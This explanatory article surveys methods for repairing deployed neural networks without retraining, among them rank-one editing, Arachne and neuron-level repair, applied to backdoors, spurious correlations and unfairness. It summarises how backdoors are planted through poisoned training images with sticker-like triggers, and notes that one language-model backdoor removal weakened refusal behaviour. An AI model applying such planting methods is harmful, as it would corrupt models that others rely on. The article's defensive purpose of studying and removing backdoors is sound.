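# Repairing deployed neural networks without retraining: methods, side effects and durability

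## What does it mean to repair a deployed network without retraining it?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts over many examples. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of road sign, or loan applications into "grant" and "refuse". Neural network repair means altering a trained model to remove one known fault while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Much of the research concerns models already in use, whose owners cannot retrain them or cannot wait for retraining to finish.

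### Why one weight affects many inputs

A classifier receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) writes the output of layer i as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ₋₁ is the previous layer's output, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and constants, and φ is the non-linear function. A final step converts the last layer's output into one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

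Every input passes through the same weights, so a change that corrects the output for one image also alters the computation for others. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) illustrates this with a toy network that has one input and three internal units. One unit is active only when the input exceeds 1. Doubling a single weight changes the network's output over that range and also lowers the threshold to 0.5, so the unit now affects inputs between 0.5 and 1 as well.

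The effect is large in real classifiers too. In *Editable Neural Networks*, Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020) took an image classifier with a test error of 6.3% and made a thousand separate edits to it, each forcing one test image to take a randomly chosen label. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps towards the desired answer. It produced the forced label in 98.8% of cases, but a single edit changed the test error by 3.8 percentage points on average. A better variant, which adjusted only one block of layers, reduced that change to 1.77 points. Most of the forced labels were wrong, so the experiment may overstate the side effects of correcting a genuine mistake, but even 1.77 points is a large change for an edit to one image.

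### Why owners do not simply retrain

Sotoudeh and Thakur list several obstacles to fixing a faulty model by adding corrected examples to its training data and training it again. Even SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier with 727,626 weights, takes days or weeks to train. The original data may be confidential medical records, or the owner may have lost it or had to delete it under privacy law. Many owners never had the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme on hidden manipulation of AI models. The programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy or download theirs and know little or nothing about how the supplier trained them.

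Retraining is also not always safer than repair. In experiments with *Arachne* (2019), an early method of targeted repair, retraining corrected more misclassified images than the repair did, but it also caused more images that had been classified correctly to be misclassified. *FairFLRep* (2025), a study of biased classifiers, says that retraining may miss the parts of the network responsible for the bias unless fairness is one of the training goals.

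A repair may also be urgent. Software engineers use "hot fix" for an unplanned change that deals with a time-critical problem in a production system. In *Hot Fixing Software*, Hanna, Clark and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 articles on the practice and found that developers relax the ordinary standards for a good fix. Because speed comes first, they skip extensive testing and accept a temporary patch that hides the symptom. However, Hanna and colleagues cite a study of the Google Play store in which emergency updates often became permanent.

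A hot fix to a neural network is a targeted correction to a model in use, made without retraining it from the start or on its full original data. It carries the same risks as a software patch, and its side effects are harder to predict. A programmer can read a patch and trace which other parts of the program depend on it, but nobody can look at a changed weight and list the inputs it will affect.

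### Three faults

Suppose a company buys a classifier that sorts photographs of German road signs into 43 classes. This is the task of GTSRB, a standard benchmark with 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, according to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025). The classifier gets excellent results on the company's own photographs, but some months later a driver reports that it classified a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

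The fault is a backdoor, a hidden rule planted during training that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears. Gu and colleagues built the first backdoored sign readers, using American traffic signs. They pasted the image of a sticker onto copies of training photographs of stop signs, labelled the copies as speed limits, and trained the network on these together with the original photographs. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network misread 90.3% of the altered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. The researchers then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed limit with 95% confidence.

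Researchers commonly judge a backdoor repair by two measurements, according to *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Testers leave out images that truly belong to that class, since a correct answer would otherwise count as a successful attack. If the company's road-sign classifier has a clean accuracy of 97.5% and an ASR of 95%, a buyer who checks only clean accuracy will see no sign of the backdoor.

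A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between an irrelevant cue and a class, which the model has come to rely on. It can arise without an attacker. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a standard example, a classifier that tells land birds from water birds by the background of the picture. Reese and colleagues call such correlations "natural trojans", give the example of a model that associates cows with grass, and warn that an attacker can exploit them much like planted triggers.

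Backdoors and spurious correlations are similar enough that *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats them as one repair problem. The method pairs each corrupted image with a cleansed version and edits the network to process the corrupted image as it already processes the cleansed one. However, a triggered backdoor produces a wrong answer, whereas a model that relies on grass to identify cows will usually be right, so its error rate on ordinary photographs may not reveal the problem.

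The third fault is unequal treatment of people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex or race. *FairQuant* (2024) defines individual fairness as f(x) = f(x′), where x is one person's data and x′ is any record that differs from it only in the protected attribute. A model that decides on loans fails this test for an applicant if changing "female" to "male" in her data turns a refusal into a grant. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, also consider a looser comparison, in which the two applicants may differ slightly in other respects, such as by a few years in age.

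Group fairness is a separate standard that compares outcomes across whole groups. A model can meet it and still treat individuals unfairly. Suppose a model refuses loans to ten women because they are women and approves loans to ten others for the same reason. The approval rate for women stays the same, but twenty decisions depended on sex.

### The formal problem

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, give a compact version of the problem that most repair methods try to solve. Let f be the faulty network, V a measure of the fault and Acc the clean accuracy. The task is to find a network f′ such that

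V(f′) ≤ τ and Acc(f′) ≥ Acc(f) − ε,

where τ is the largest tolerable amount of the fault and ε is the largest tolerable loss of accuracy. For the road-sign model, V is the ASR. With τ at 5% and ε at one percentage point, the repaired model may send at most 5% of the stickered signs to the attacker's class, and its clean accuracy must stay at or above 96.5%. For unfairness, Sun and colleagues let V measure how far the model's predictions for one group diverge from its predictions for another. That is a group standard, so a network could satisfy the inequality and still fail the loan applicant above.

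Even with the right V, satisfying the two inequalities does not guarantee a good repair. A low ASR does not mean that the model's answers are correct. If the repaired model reads a stickered stop sign as a no-entry sign, the attack has failed but the classification is still wrong. The choice of inputs in V also matters. *Efficacy* means that the fault is gone on the cases the fix was built for. For example, if engineers collect fifty photographs of stickered stop signs, the repaired model reads all fifty as stop signs. A lookup table that stores the right answers for those photographs would achieve the same result. Sinitsin and colleagues note that practitioners do use such tables, but that a small change in the input, such as a new viewpoint, defeats them.

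*Generalisation* means that the repair also fixes the fault in other cases of the same kind. For example, the model reads the stop sign correctly when the sticker is crooked or the photograph was taken at dusk. Ma and colleagues' main criticism of earlier fairness repairs is that they correct a sample of unfair pairs and may leave similar pairs uncorrected. Testing on held-out examples, which were not used to build the fix, can reveal this failure.

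The accuracy condition has its own weakness, because an average can hide new errors. A model that scores 97.5% on the 12,630 GTSRB test images makes about 316 mistakes. A repaired model with the same score could make 316 different mistakes, misreading signs that the old model read correctly, with no drop in measured accuracy. The losses can also be concentrated in one class. Song and colleagues show that when all classes are equally common in the test set, a drop in one class's accuracy is divided by the number of classes in the overall average. With 43 equally common classes, a 40-point drop on one kind of sign lowers overall accuracy by 0.93 points, which is within the one-point allowance.

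*Preservation* is the stricter requirement that whatever the model got right before the fix, it still gets right afterwards. For example, it must still read every 60 km/h sign that it read correctly last week. Several authors instead require *locality*, which means that answers on unrelated inputs should not change at all. A fix that happens to correct an unrelated mistake violates locality but not preservation.

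The inequalities also leave out *durability*, which means that the fix still holds after the model is changed again. For example, the sticker should remain harmless after the company updates the classifier with photographs from a new camera. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which backdoors returned in models whose ASR had been low after repair. Early researchers left durability out of their criteria. Sinitsin and colleagues required reliability, locality and efficiency of an edit; Sotoudeh and Thakur required efficacy, generalisation, locality and efficiency. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) listed eight criteria, none of them durability, although they observed that one repair can undo an earlier one.

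### What passes as "without retraining"

The formal problem allows any method of producing f′, including full retraining. The phrase "without retraining" adds the restriction, but researchers use it loosely. Fu and Li group retraining and fine-tuning together, separately from direct changes to weights and additions to the network, and *PRUNE* (2025) uses much the same grouping. Song and colleagues, by contrast, count fine-tuning on a limited amount of trusted data as repair.

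At one end of the range, repairs leave the weights unchanged. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) describes a method that estimates the direction in which a trigger shifts the network's internal values, then subtracts that shift for each input while the model is running. Fu and Li also keep the original weights, but they attach a small extra network whose output corrects the original's in a narrow region around the faulty input and falls to zero outside it.

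Calculated changes to the weights lie in the middle. Yang and colleagues solve an equation to find a single correction to one layer, and report success with as few as one cleansed sample. Other methods search for a few faulty neurons. Fu and Li describe work from 2020 that uses a solver to find the smallest sufficient change to the output layer.

Brief fine-tuning, at the far end of the range, resumes gradient descent on a small clean sample. It doesn't need the original training set, but it can change every weight, and Sotoudeh and Thakur warn that the model may forget part of what it learned from the larger set. Fine-tuning can also leave the fault in place. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs, keeping the earlier layers fixed. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and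 61.6% when the trigger was present.

Some methods fit more than one of these categories. Ma and colleagues first fine-tune every layer except the last by gradient descent, using a small set of training data. They then solve for new last-layer weights, which gives a mathematical guarantee of fairness. It is reasonable to call this repair without retraining, as long as the description also mentions the fine-tuning, because the method does not require starting again or having the full original data. An owner with no clean data could not use it.

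### Beginnings

Backdoor removal is slightly older than general repair. *Fine-Pruning* dealt with a backdoored traffic-sign network in 2018, while general repair became a subject in its own right between about 2019 and 2021. *Arachne* appeared in December 2019 and *Editable Neural Networks* in 2020. The methods of Sotoudeh and Thakur and of Fu and Li, both of which have mathematical guarantees, followed in 2021.

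*Editable Neural Networks* is an early statement of the field's basic aim, to patch a mistake on one input without affecting the network's outputs on others. Sinitsin and colleagues prepared the network for this during training by repeatedly simulating an edit, then penalising the network if the edit failed or its other predictions changed. In their image experiment, this cut the side effect of an edit from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points and left the test error almost unchanged at 6.31%. The preparation must happen before anyone knows of a fault, so it cannot help a company that has already bought a road-sign classifier trained without it.

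## How can a calculated change to one layer redirect a wrong prediction?

Even if nobody prepared a classifier for editing, its owner can repair it by calculating a change to the weights of a single layer. One method, rank-one editing, changes the layer so that its output for a stop sign with a sticker matches its existing output for the same sign without the sticker. The later layers then receive the same numbers in both cases, so they give the same answer.

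### A layer as a memory

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, developed the method for networks that generate images. They treated a layer as a memory, an idea that dates from the early 1970s. The layer takes in a list of numbers k, which they call the key, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and puts out a second list v, the value:

v = Wk.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image. Each position has its own key, which describes what the earlier layers detected there. Bau and colleagues found that one key matches similar objects in many images, so a new value for that key changes how the network handles the object wherever it appears. In the road-sign classifier, k* is the key for a patch of stop sign with a sticker on it, and v* is the value that the layer computes for the same patch without the sticker. The repair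 has to find new weights W′ for which W′k* = v*.

Many matrices meet that condition. Bau and colleagues choose the one that changes the layer's other outputs least. If the columns of K are the keys from a large set of ordinary images and the columns of V are their values, the problem is to

minimise ‖V − W′K‖² subject to W′k* = v*,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences. The solution has the form

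W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with C = KKᵀ.

C measures how strongly each pair of features occurs together across the ordinary keys. It does not depend on the fault, so an owner can compute it once and reuse it. Multiplying k* by the inverse, C⁻¹, plays down the features that are common among the ordinary keys and emphasises those that set k* apart. The result, C⁻¹k*, is the direction of the edit. Λ is a list with one number for each output feature, which sets how far that output moves. The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of that row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

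The formula comes from least squares. The original weights minimise the error on the stored pairs, so WC = VKᵀ. The extra condition on k* adds one term, giving W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the formula.

For any key k, the edit changes the layer's output by Λ(k*ᵀC⁻¹k). The term in brackets is a single number that measures how much k overlaps with k*, using C to discount what the ordinary keys have in common. If it is zero, the output for k stays the same.

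### A worked example

Suppose that each key has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the network has detected a red octagon, and the second is 1 if it has detected a yellow square. A clean stop sign has the key (1,0), and a stop sign with the sticker has the key k* = (1,1). If C counts both keys, then, writing each matrix row by row,

C = [2 1; 1 1], C⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2] and C⁻¹k* = (0,1).

The octagon, which both keys share, has dropped out, leaving only the yellow square. The edit therefore adds Λ times the key's second number to the output. The clean sign's second number is 0, so its output does not change. The stickered sign's second number is 1, so its output moves by Λ.

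Suppose the layer's two outputs measure the evidence for "stop" and for "speed limit". Before the edit, the clean sign produces (1,0) and the stickered sign produces (1,3), so the network classifies the stickered sign as a speed limit. The target v* is (1,0), which makes Λ = (0,−3). After the edit, both signs produce (1,0), and the network classifies both as stop signs.

A third key, (0,1), represents a yellow square with no octagon, as on a sign with a yellow background. If no such image contributed to C, the edit also shifts this key's output by Λ, from (0,3) to (0,0). A classifier that used the yellow background to recognise a genuine speed limit sign can no longer use it.

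Including the third key in C would only spread the damage. Because (1,1) is the sum of (1,0) and (0,1), the layer's output for the stickered sign is always the sum of its outputs for the other two. Any matrix that changes the output for the stickered sign must therefore change at least one of the other outputs. With all three keys in C, the formula lowers the speed-limit evidence by 1.5 for each of the other two keys, instead of by 3 for one of them.

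Real layers have hundreds of features but handle far more keys than that, so some overlap is unavoidable. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024), a study of repeated edits to language models, gives the general condition. An edit leaves another key's output unchanged only if the two keys are at right angles after a rescaling based on C, that is, if k*ᵀC⁻¹k = 0.

In practice, a layer applies non-linear steps after the multiplication, so no formula gives Λ. Bau and colleagues keep the calculated direction C⁻¹k* fixed and use gradient descent to search for the Λ that brings the layer's output closest to v*.

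### From image generators to classifiers

In one test, Bau and colleagues used a rank-one edit to repair a generator of church photographs that had learned to reproduce stock-photo watermarks. A sample of 1,000 images contained 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 along the bottom. Switching off the 30 units most closely associated with the text left six watermarks, while switching off 60 left four and began to distort the churches. The rank-one edit removed all the watermarks.

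In a second test, Bau and colleagues edited the generator to draw trees where it had drawn domes. The rank-one edit, which fixed the direction of the change, converted 48.65% of dome pixels and scored 0.03 on a measure of unwanted change elsewhere in the picture. When they let gradient descent change any weight in the same layer, it converted 41.32% of the pixels and the unwanted change rose to 0.45. Restricting the edit to one layer limited the side effects only when the direction was also fixed.

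Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted the method to classifiers. They take an ordinary image x and an altered copy x′. The keys are the activations for x′ just before the chosen layer, and the values are the activations for x just after it. The method uses no class labels.

In the first test, the researchers pasted snow over the road in one picture of a police van and edited a classifier to process the snowy road as it processed the bare one. They then tested the edited classifier on real photographs of other things on snow, with about twenty for each of six classes, such as fire trucks and school buses, and nine of traffic lights. The edit reduced errors in several classes, whereas fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. The side effect was small, with the edited model misclassifying three more of 246 ordinary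 test images containing snow than the original did.

The second test concerned a spurious cue. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, labels a teapot as an iPod if someone sticks a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. One edit, which mapped the written word to a blank area, corrected every such error in photographs of six household objects. Fine-tuning the same layer and all later ones corrected most of the errors, but the model then associated the word with teapots and misclassified more pictures of real iPods. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) reports that switching off a few components of a different CLIP model raised its accuracy on images with misleading text from 51% to 89%.

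Santurkar and colleagues also built a large set of artificial test cases, such as cars with wooden wheels. With three example pairs from one class, editing often cut errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it corrected. Editing was much less effective without the rank-one restriction, probably because the layer then had enough freedom to fit the few examples without learning anything general.

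These edits needed more data than the examples alone. Santurkar and colleagues computed C from the whole test set. In the artificial cases, they also used held-out altered images to choose the layer and the other settings, and considered only settings that reduced accuracy by no more than 0.25 percentage points.

### Is a known fault easier to correct?

Snow on roads was new, or nearly new, to the classifier. Yang and colleagues, who presented their method at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, argue that rank-one editing is better suited to correcting a fault the model has already learned than to teaching it something new.

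A backdoored model learned from both clean and triggered images, so it responds consistently to the trigger internally and already computes the right value for the clean image. The edit only has to connect the two. An unfamiliar kind of input may produce keys that vary from one image to the next, in which case a repairer needs more samples to estimate them. If δ measures that variation, Yang and colleagues' bound guarantees an average squared error below ε² only with at least δ/ε² samples. The backdoor's advantage lies in its consistent key, since Santurkar and colleagues also took their values from images that the model handled well.

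The rest of Yang and colleagues' argument, which concerns C, is weaker. They say that if part of k* cannot be produced by combining the stored keys, C contains no information about that part, and the edit will disturb existing behaviour. Their own setting avoids the problem because they include the corrupted images' keys in K. But C has an inverse only when the stored keys span the whole space, and in that case every possible key is a combination of them. If they do not span it, the leftover part of k* is at right angles to every stored key, so an edit in that direction can change the layer's output only for keys left out of K. In the worked example, (0,1) is the part of k* that the clean key (1,0) cannot produce, and the edit did not change the layer's output for the clean key.

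### Choosing the layer

Santurkar and colleagues got better results from editing deeper layers, and edited the last convolutional layer in both of their real-world tests. Yang and colleagues edited eight layers of an image classifier one at a time and found that the best layer to edit varied with the fault and the dataset. They therefore estimate in advance which layer will respond most to an edit.

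The estimate uses attribution, a way of dividing a change in the model's output among its internal features. Let x̃ be the corrupted image and x the cleansed one. The method moves from x̃ to x in a straight line, blending one picture into the other, and measures along the way how sensitive the output f is to each feature of layer l. Feature i receives the score

Mᵢˡ = (fₗ(x)ᵢ − fₗ(x̃)ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂fₗ,ᵢ along the line),

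where fₗ is the layer's output. The score is the amount by which the feature changes, multiplied by the average effect of such a change on the prediction. In principle the scores within each layer add up to the whole change in the prediction, f(x) − f(x̃), which puts all the layers on the same scale. Yang and colleagues then multiply the scores by (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, the direction that a rank-one edit would take in that layer, and choose the layer with the largest result. To save time they estimate the average from only two points on the line.

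The estimate was checked by editing every candidate layer and ranking the results. It picked the best layer in 80% of cases for each of two ResNet architectures and in 50% for EfficientNet-B4. The best layer was always among its top five, out of eight to sixteen candidates. These results are far better than chance, but the test covered only five models of each ResNet type and two of EfficientNet-B4.

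*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) instead trains a second network to select the weights to change. A visible trace of a fault does not always show where to edit. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) could often identify part of a trigger phrase from the early layers of small language models, but restoring all the weights examined to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

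### Editing within an accuracy budget

Yang and colleagues repeat these steps in a loop they call dynamic rectifying. The owner sets a target for the remaining gap between the model's outputs on x and x̃, and a limit on lost accuracy. The program selects a layer, makes a rank-one edit there, and measures both quantities again. If the lost accuracy is within the limit, the program keeps the edit and repeats the process, perhaps on another layer. It stops when the gap meets the target or when an edit exceeds the limit, in which case it returns the last acceptable version. Yang and colleagues compare this method with a static version that edits only the final layer.

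For the main backdoor test, a half-transparent Firefox logo was blended into 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.1% of those in ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) after each repair. "Pruning" disables suspect neurons, and A-ClArC, an earlier method, adds a module to the network to compensate for the unwanted cue.

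| Repair | Cleansed images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Brief fine-tuning | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Brief fine-tuning | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Pruning | 20 | 89.70% | 12.19% | 65.59% | 13.81% |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 92.53% | 6.32% | 67.17% | 8.73% |
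| Rank-one, final layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rank-one, dynamic | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one, dynamic | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

On CIFAR-10, repairing the model with one cleansed image removed almost all of the backdoor and lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. The same repair on ImageNet lowered accuracy by 2.28 points, most of the three-point drop allowed, but using twenty images reduced the loss to 0.21 points. A second logo was harder to remove from the ImageNet model, with an attack success rate of 6.15% after the one-image repair.

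In the comparison with fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues retrained only the last convolutional layer, so their figures are weak evidence of how well fine-tuning the whole network on the same twenty images would work.

They also tested whether the repair carries over to other forms of the trigger. They trained a model on logos in several positions and edited it using one image with the logo in the bottom right corner. The ASR fell from 99.74% to 6.36% for that position, and from more than 99% to between 8.9% and 9.5% for three others. A convolutional layer should transfer the repair this way because it applies the same weights at every position. In a similar test with four levels of trigger visibility, one edit reduced the ASR from at least 95% to between 5.2% and 7.9%.

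These results are evidence of generalisation only to variants that the attacker planted in training. All the remaining rates are also above the 5% limit set earlier for the road-sign classifier.

### When the model was right for the wrong reason

To test the method on spurious correlations, Yang and colleagues added the logo to half of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class without changing their labels. After training, the model classified 94.42% of that class correctly without the logo and 100% with it, so it was using the logo as a cue.

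Dynamic editing with twenty cleansed images reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without the logo from 5.58 points to 0.12, and kept accuracy on the logo-free images at 94.30%. Fine-tuning on twenty images widened the gap to 10.65 points because the model got worse on images without the logo. P-ClArC, a method that projects the cue out of the network's internal values, almost closed the gap, but its accuracy on logo-free images was only 16.89%. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a repair is good, since a model that fails on both kinds of image can also have a small gap.

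The skin-lesion test used a cue that was already in the data. In the ISIC collection of medical photographs, coloured patches appear on the skin in some pictures of benign lesions but in none of malignant ones. A classifier correctly identified 87.5% of benign lesions with a patch but only 61.5% of those without. Yang and colleagues covered the patches in ten pictures with skin copied from elsewhere in the same picture, and used these pictures for the edit. Accuracy on benign lesions then fell to 62.5% with a patch and was 61.0% without one, while overall accuracy rose from 79% to 80%. Fine-tuning on ten pictures left a gap of 21 points between the two groups.

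This repair turned many correct answers into wrong ones, so it fails by the definition of preservation used so far. The owner should still want it, because the model had relied on the patch to classify those lesions, and the edit exposed how poorly it classified them without it. When a repair targets a spurious correlation, preservation can only sensibly apply to answers that did not depend on the spurious cue. The edit also added no new information about lesions to the model, so a clinic would still have a classifier that misses almost four in ten benign cases.

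The method helped less where the cue was the whole background. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds, ten cleansed images raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 62.90% to 69.18%. Overall accuracy barely changed. Yang and colleagues also tried a set of handwritten digits, each with an empty block above or below it. One cleansed image reduced a measure of the model's reliance on the empty block from 3.597 to 2.417, leaving much of the reliance in place.

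### What the owner needs

Rank-one editing works only on a fault that somebody has already found. The driver's report gives the road-sign company one photograph from which to compute k*, but a company that only suspects a backdoor has no k* to put into the formula.

The edit also needs a copy of the image with the trigger removed. Yang and colleagues say this cleaning can be rough, since their edit uses the whole image and does not require anyone to know exactly which pixels form the trigger. That is plausible for a sticker or a coloured patch, but their backdoor experiments all used a visible logo. They argue that success against such a powerful trigger should extend to subtler attacks, but a trigger's power does not determine how hard it is to remove. If an attacker slightly distorts the whole picture, the owner may see nothing to paint out.

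The third requirement is that the model was trained on both corrupted and clean images. This is always true of a backdoored model, but not of a classifier that misreads signs in fog because its training data contained no fog. Editing that classifier is closer to Santurkar and colleagues' snow problem.

Finally, the owner must be able to measure accuracy while editing. The "one cleansed image" is only the repair set. The owner also needs ordinary images to compute C and labelled images to check accuracy against the budget after every edit. The road-sign company could use its own test photographs for both, if it set others aside to judge the finished repair.

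Yang and colleagues set generous budgets, allowing a loss of three percentage points for backdoors, five for skin lesions and seven for the planted spurious cues. On the GTSRB test set, a three-point loss would mean about 379 more errors.

A budget also covers only the behaviour that the owner measures. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) edited image classifiers by several methods and tested them on blurred and otherwise degraded pictures. Every method made the models less accurate on these pictures. Rank-one editing did less damage than fine-tuning the same layer, but testing only on sharp photographs would not have revealed either loss.

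Language models provide a clearer example of damage outside the measured task. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, removed known backdoors with a related calculation. They found the direction in which the trigger shifts a model's internal values and altered the weights so the layers could no longer produce that shift. The direction overlapped with those involved in refusing harmful requests, and removing it alone made the model more likely to comply with such requests. Kim and colleagues had to identify four refusal directions and require the edit to preserve them.

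Even that was not enough on its own, because changing one layer alters the inputs to all the layers after it. So they edited the layers in order, recomputed the internal values each time, and corrected the drift in refusal. Yang and colleagues can also use their loop to edit several layers in succession, but they leave the effect of many repeated edits to future work.

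## How can a repair find and change only the faulty neurons?

Rank-one editing adjusts a whole layer in one calculated direction. Another family of repairs changes only a few weights, perhaps a dozen out of many thousands. These repairs use two steps from software debugging. The first, fault localisation, ranks parts of the network by how strongly they seem to contribute to the fault. The second searches for new values for the highest-ranked parts.

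Programmers often localise a fault by running tests. A line of code looks suspicious if many failing tests execute it and few passing tests do. *Arachne* applied this method to neural networks in 2019, using misclassified images as the failing tests and correctly classified images as the passing ones. However, every image passes through almost every weight, so Arachne has to measure how much each weight matters rather than whether it was used.

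### How Arachne chooses the weights

Take a weight wᵢⱼ that connects neuron i, whose output is oᵢ, to neuron j in the next layer. Arachne gives it two scores:

gradient loss = |∂L/∂wᵢⱼ|

forward impact = (oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂oⱼ

L is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, so the gradient loss shows how much the error would change if the weight changed slightly. The forward impact multiplies the fraction, which is the share of neuron j's input that arrives through this weight, by neuron j's effect on the network's output, O. Arachne uses both scores because a weight can strongly influence the output without being responsible for the mistake.

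The program calculates each score on the misclassified images and again on an equal number of correctly classified ones. It divides the first result by one plus the second, which favours weights that matter more for the errors than for the correct answers. It then keeps every weight unless another weight is higher on both scores. For example, if three weights score (9,2), (4,7) and (3,1), the program drops the third because the first is higher on both scores, and keeps the other two. In one experiment, this left an average of 12 weights for a CIFAR-10 image classifier, 8 for a Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier and 14 for a GTSRB road-sign classifier.

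### Searching for new values

Arachne looks for better values by differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves them over many generations. Each candidate here is a full set of new values for the chosen weights. To make a new candidate, the program picks three existing ones at random and calculates

v = x₁ + F(x₂ − x₃),

where F is a random number between 0.5 and 1. It mixes v with a fourth candidate and keeps the mixture if it performs at least as well as that fourth one. The default is 100 candidates and at most 100 generations.

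Performance is the sum of the scores on all the images. A correctly classified image scores 1, and a misclassified one scores 1/(loss + 1), which rises as the model gets closer to the right answer. The program multiplies the scores of the originally misclassified images by a factor α, usually 10. Making the model more confident about images it already classifies correctly does not improve performance, because their scores are already at the maximum.

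Arachne's search method, differential evolution, seems to work better here than gradient descent. When Arachne's developers retrained the same few weights by gradient descent, the number of targeted errors almost never changed. They suggest that gradient descent can work poorly when the error rises and falls unevenly as the weights change, and that differential evolution can overcome this problem.

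### Specific faults and scattered errors

Arachne works best on one specific confusion, such as a model repeatedly mistaking one class of image for another. Its developers targeted the three most common confusions in each of five image classifiers. On images not used in the repair, Arachne corrected an average of 61.3% of the targeted errors. The slowest of these repairs, on a road-sign classifier, took about 23 minutes.

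It did much worse on a random tenth of all the errors a classifier made, correcting 10.8% of them on CIFAR-10, 8.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 13.0% on GTSRB. The CIFAR-10 repair also broke about 3.1% of previously correct answers, leaving 14 fewer correct answers overall. Scattered errors probably have many causes, so changing a dozen weights cannot fix them all.

An independent comparison, *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It tested 16 repair methods on ordinary misclassifications, using the same data splits for each. Methods that changed selected neurons corrected 7.32% of errors on average and lowered accuracy by 1.01%. Methods that retrained or fine-tuned the whole model corrected 14.82% and raised accuracy by 0.17%. On the largest network, an ImageNet classifier with 249 layers, Arachne corrected only 0.34% of the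 errors. The study did not test backdoors, where a single planted rule causes all the errors and selective repair should have a better chance.

Bias falls somewhere between a single rule and scattered errors. Arachne was tested on a gender classifier trained on face photographs, only 22.41% of which showed women. The classifier misclassified 13.2% of women and 2.7% of men. The repair used 18 misclassified photographs of women and all the photographs that the model had classified correctly. Afterwards the error rate fell to 11.5% for women but rose to 5.6% for men.

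The gap between the sexes shrank from 10.5 percentage points to 5.9, but mainly because the model got worse at classifying men. Among 1,000 faces with the same share of women, the repair would correct about four errors on women and add about 22 on men. It did little for the group it was supposed to help, though the developers argue that an owner may need to rebalance a biased model quickly even if it becomes less accurate. The same trade-off appears between other classes. In one CIFAR-10 repair, one class gained 40 points while the class that the model had confused it with lost 37.

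### Other ways to find suspect neurons

Later methods keep the two steps but change how they rank neurons or what they do with the ranked neurons. CARE estimates each neuron's causal effect on the fault, or how much the fault would change if that neuron's value were set from outside the network. It then searches for new weights using particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidates through the possible values towards the best ones found so far.

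IDNN, from 2024, freezes the suspect neurons, so that each gives the same output whatever the input, instead of searching for new weights. Pruning, a common defence against backdoors, is the special case in which that output is zero. INNER, also from 2024, uses probes, small tests of how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. It then optimises the suspect neurons until they respond to faulty inputs much as they do to normal ones. In You and colleagues' comparison, INNER corrected more errors than Arachne on several datasets but also reduced accuracy more.

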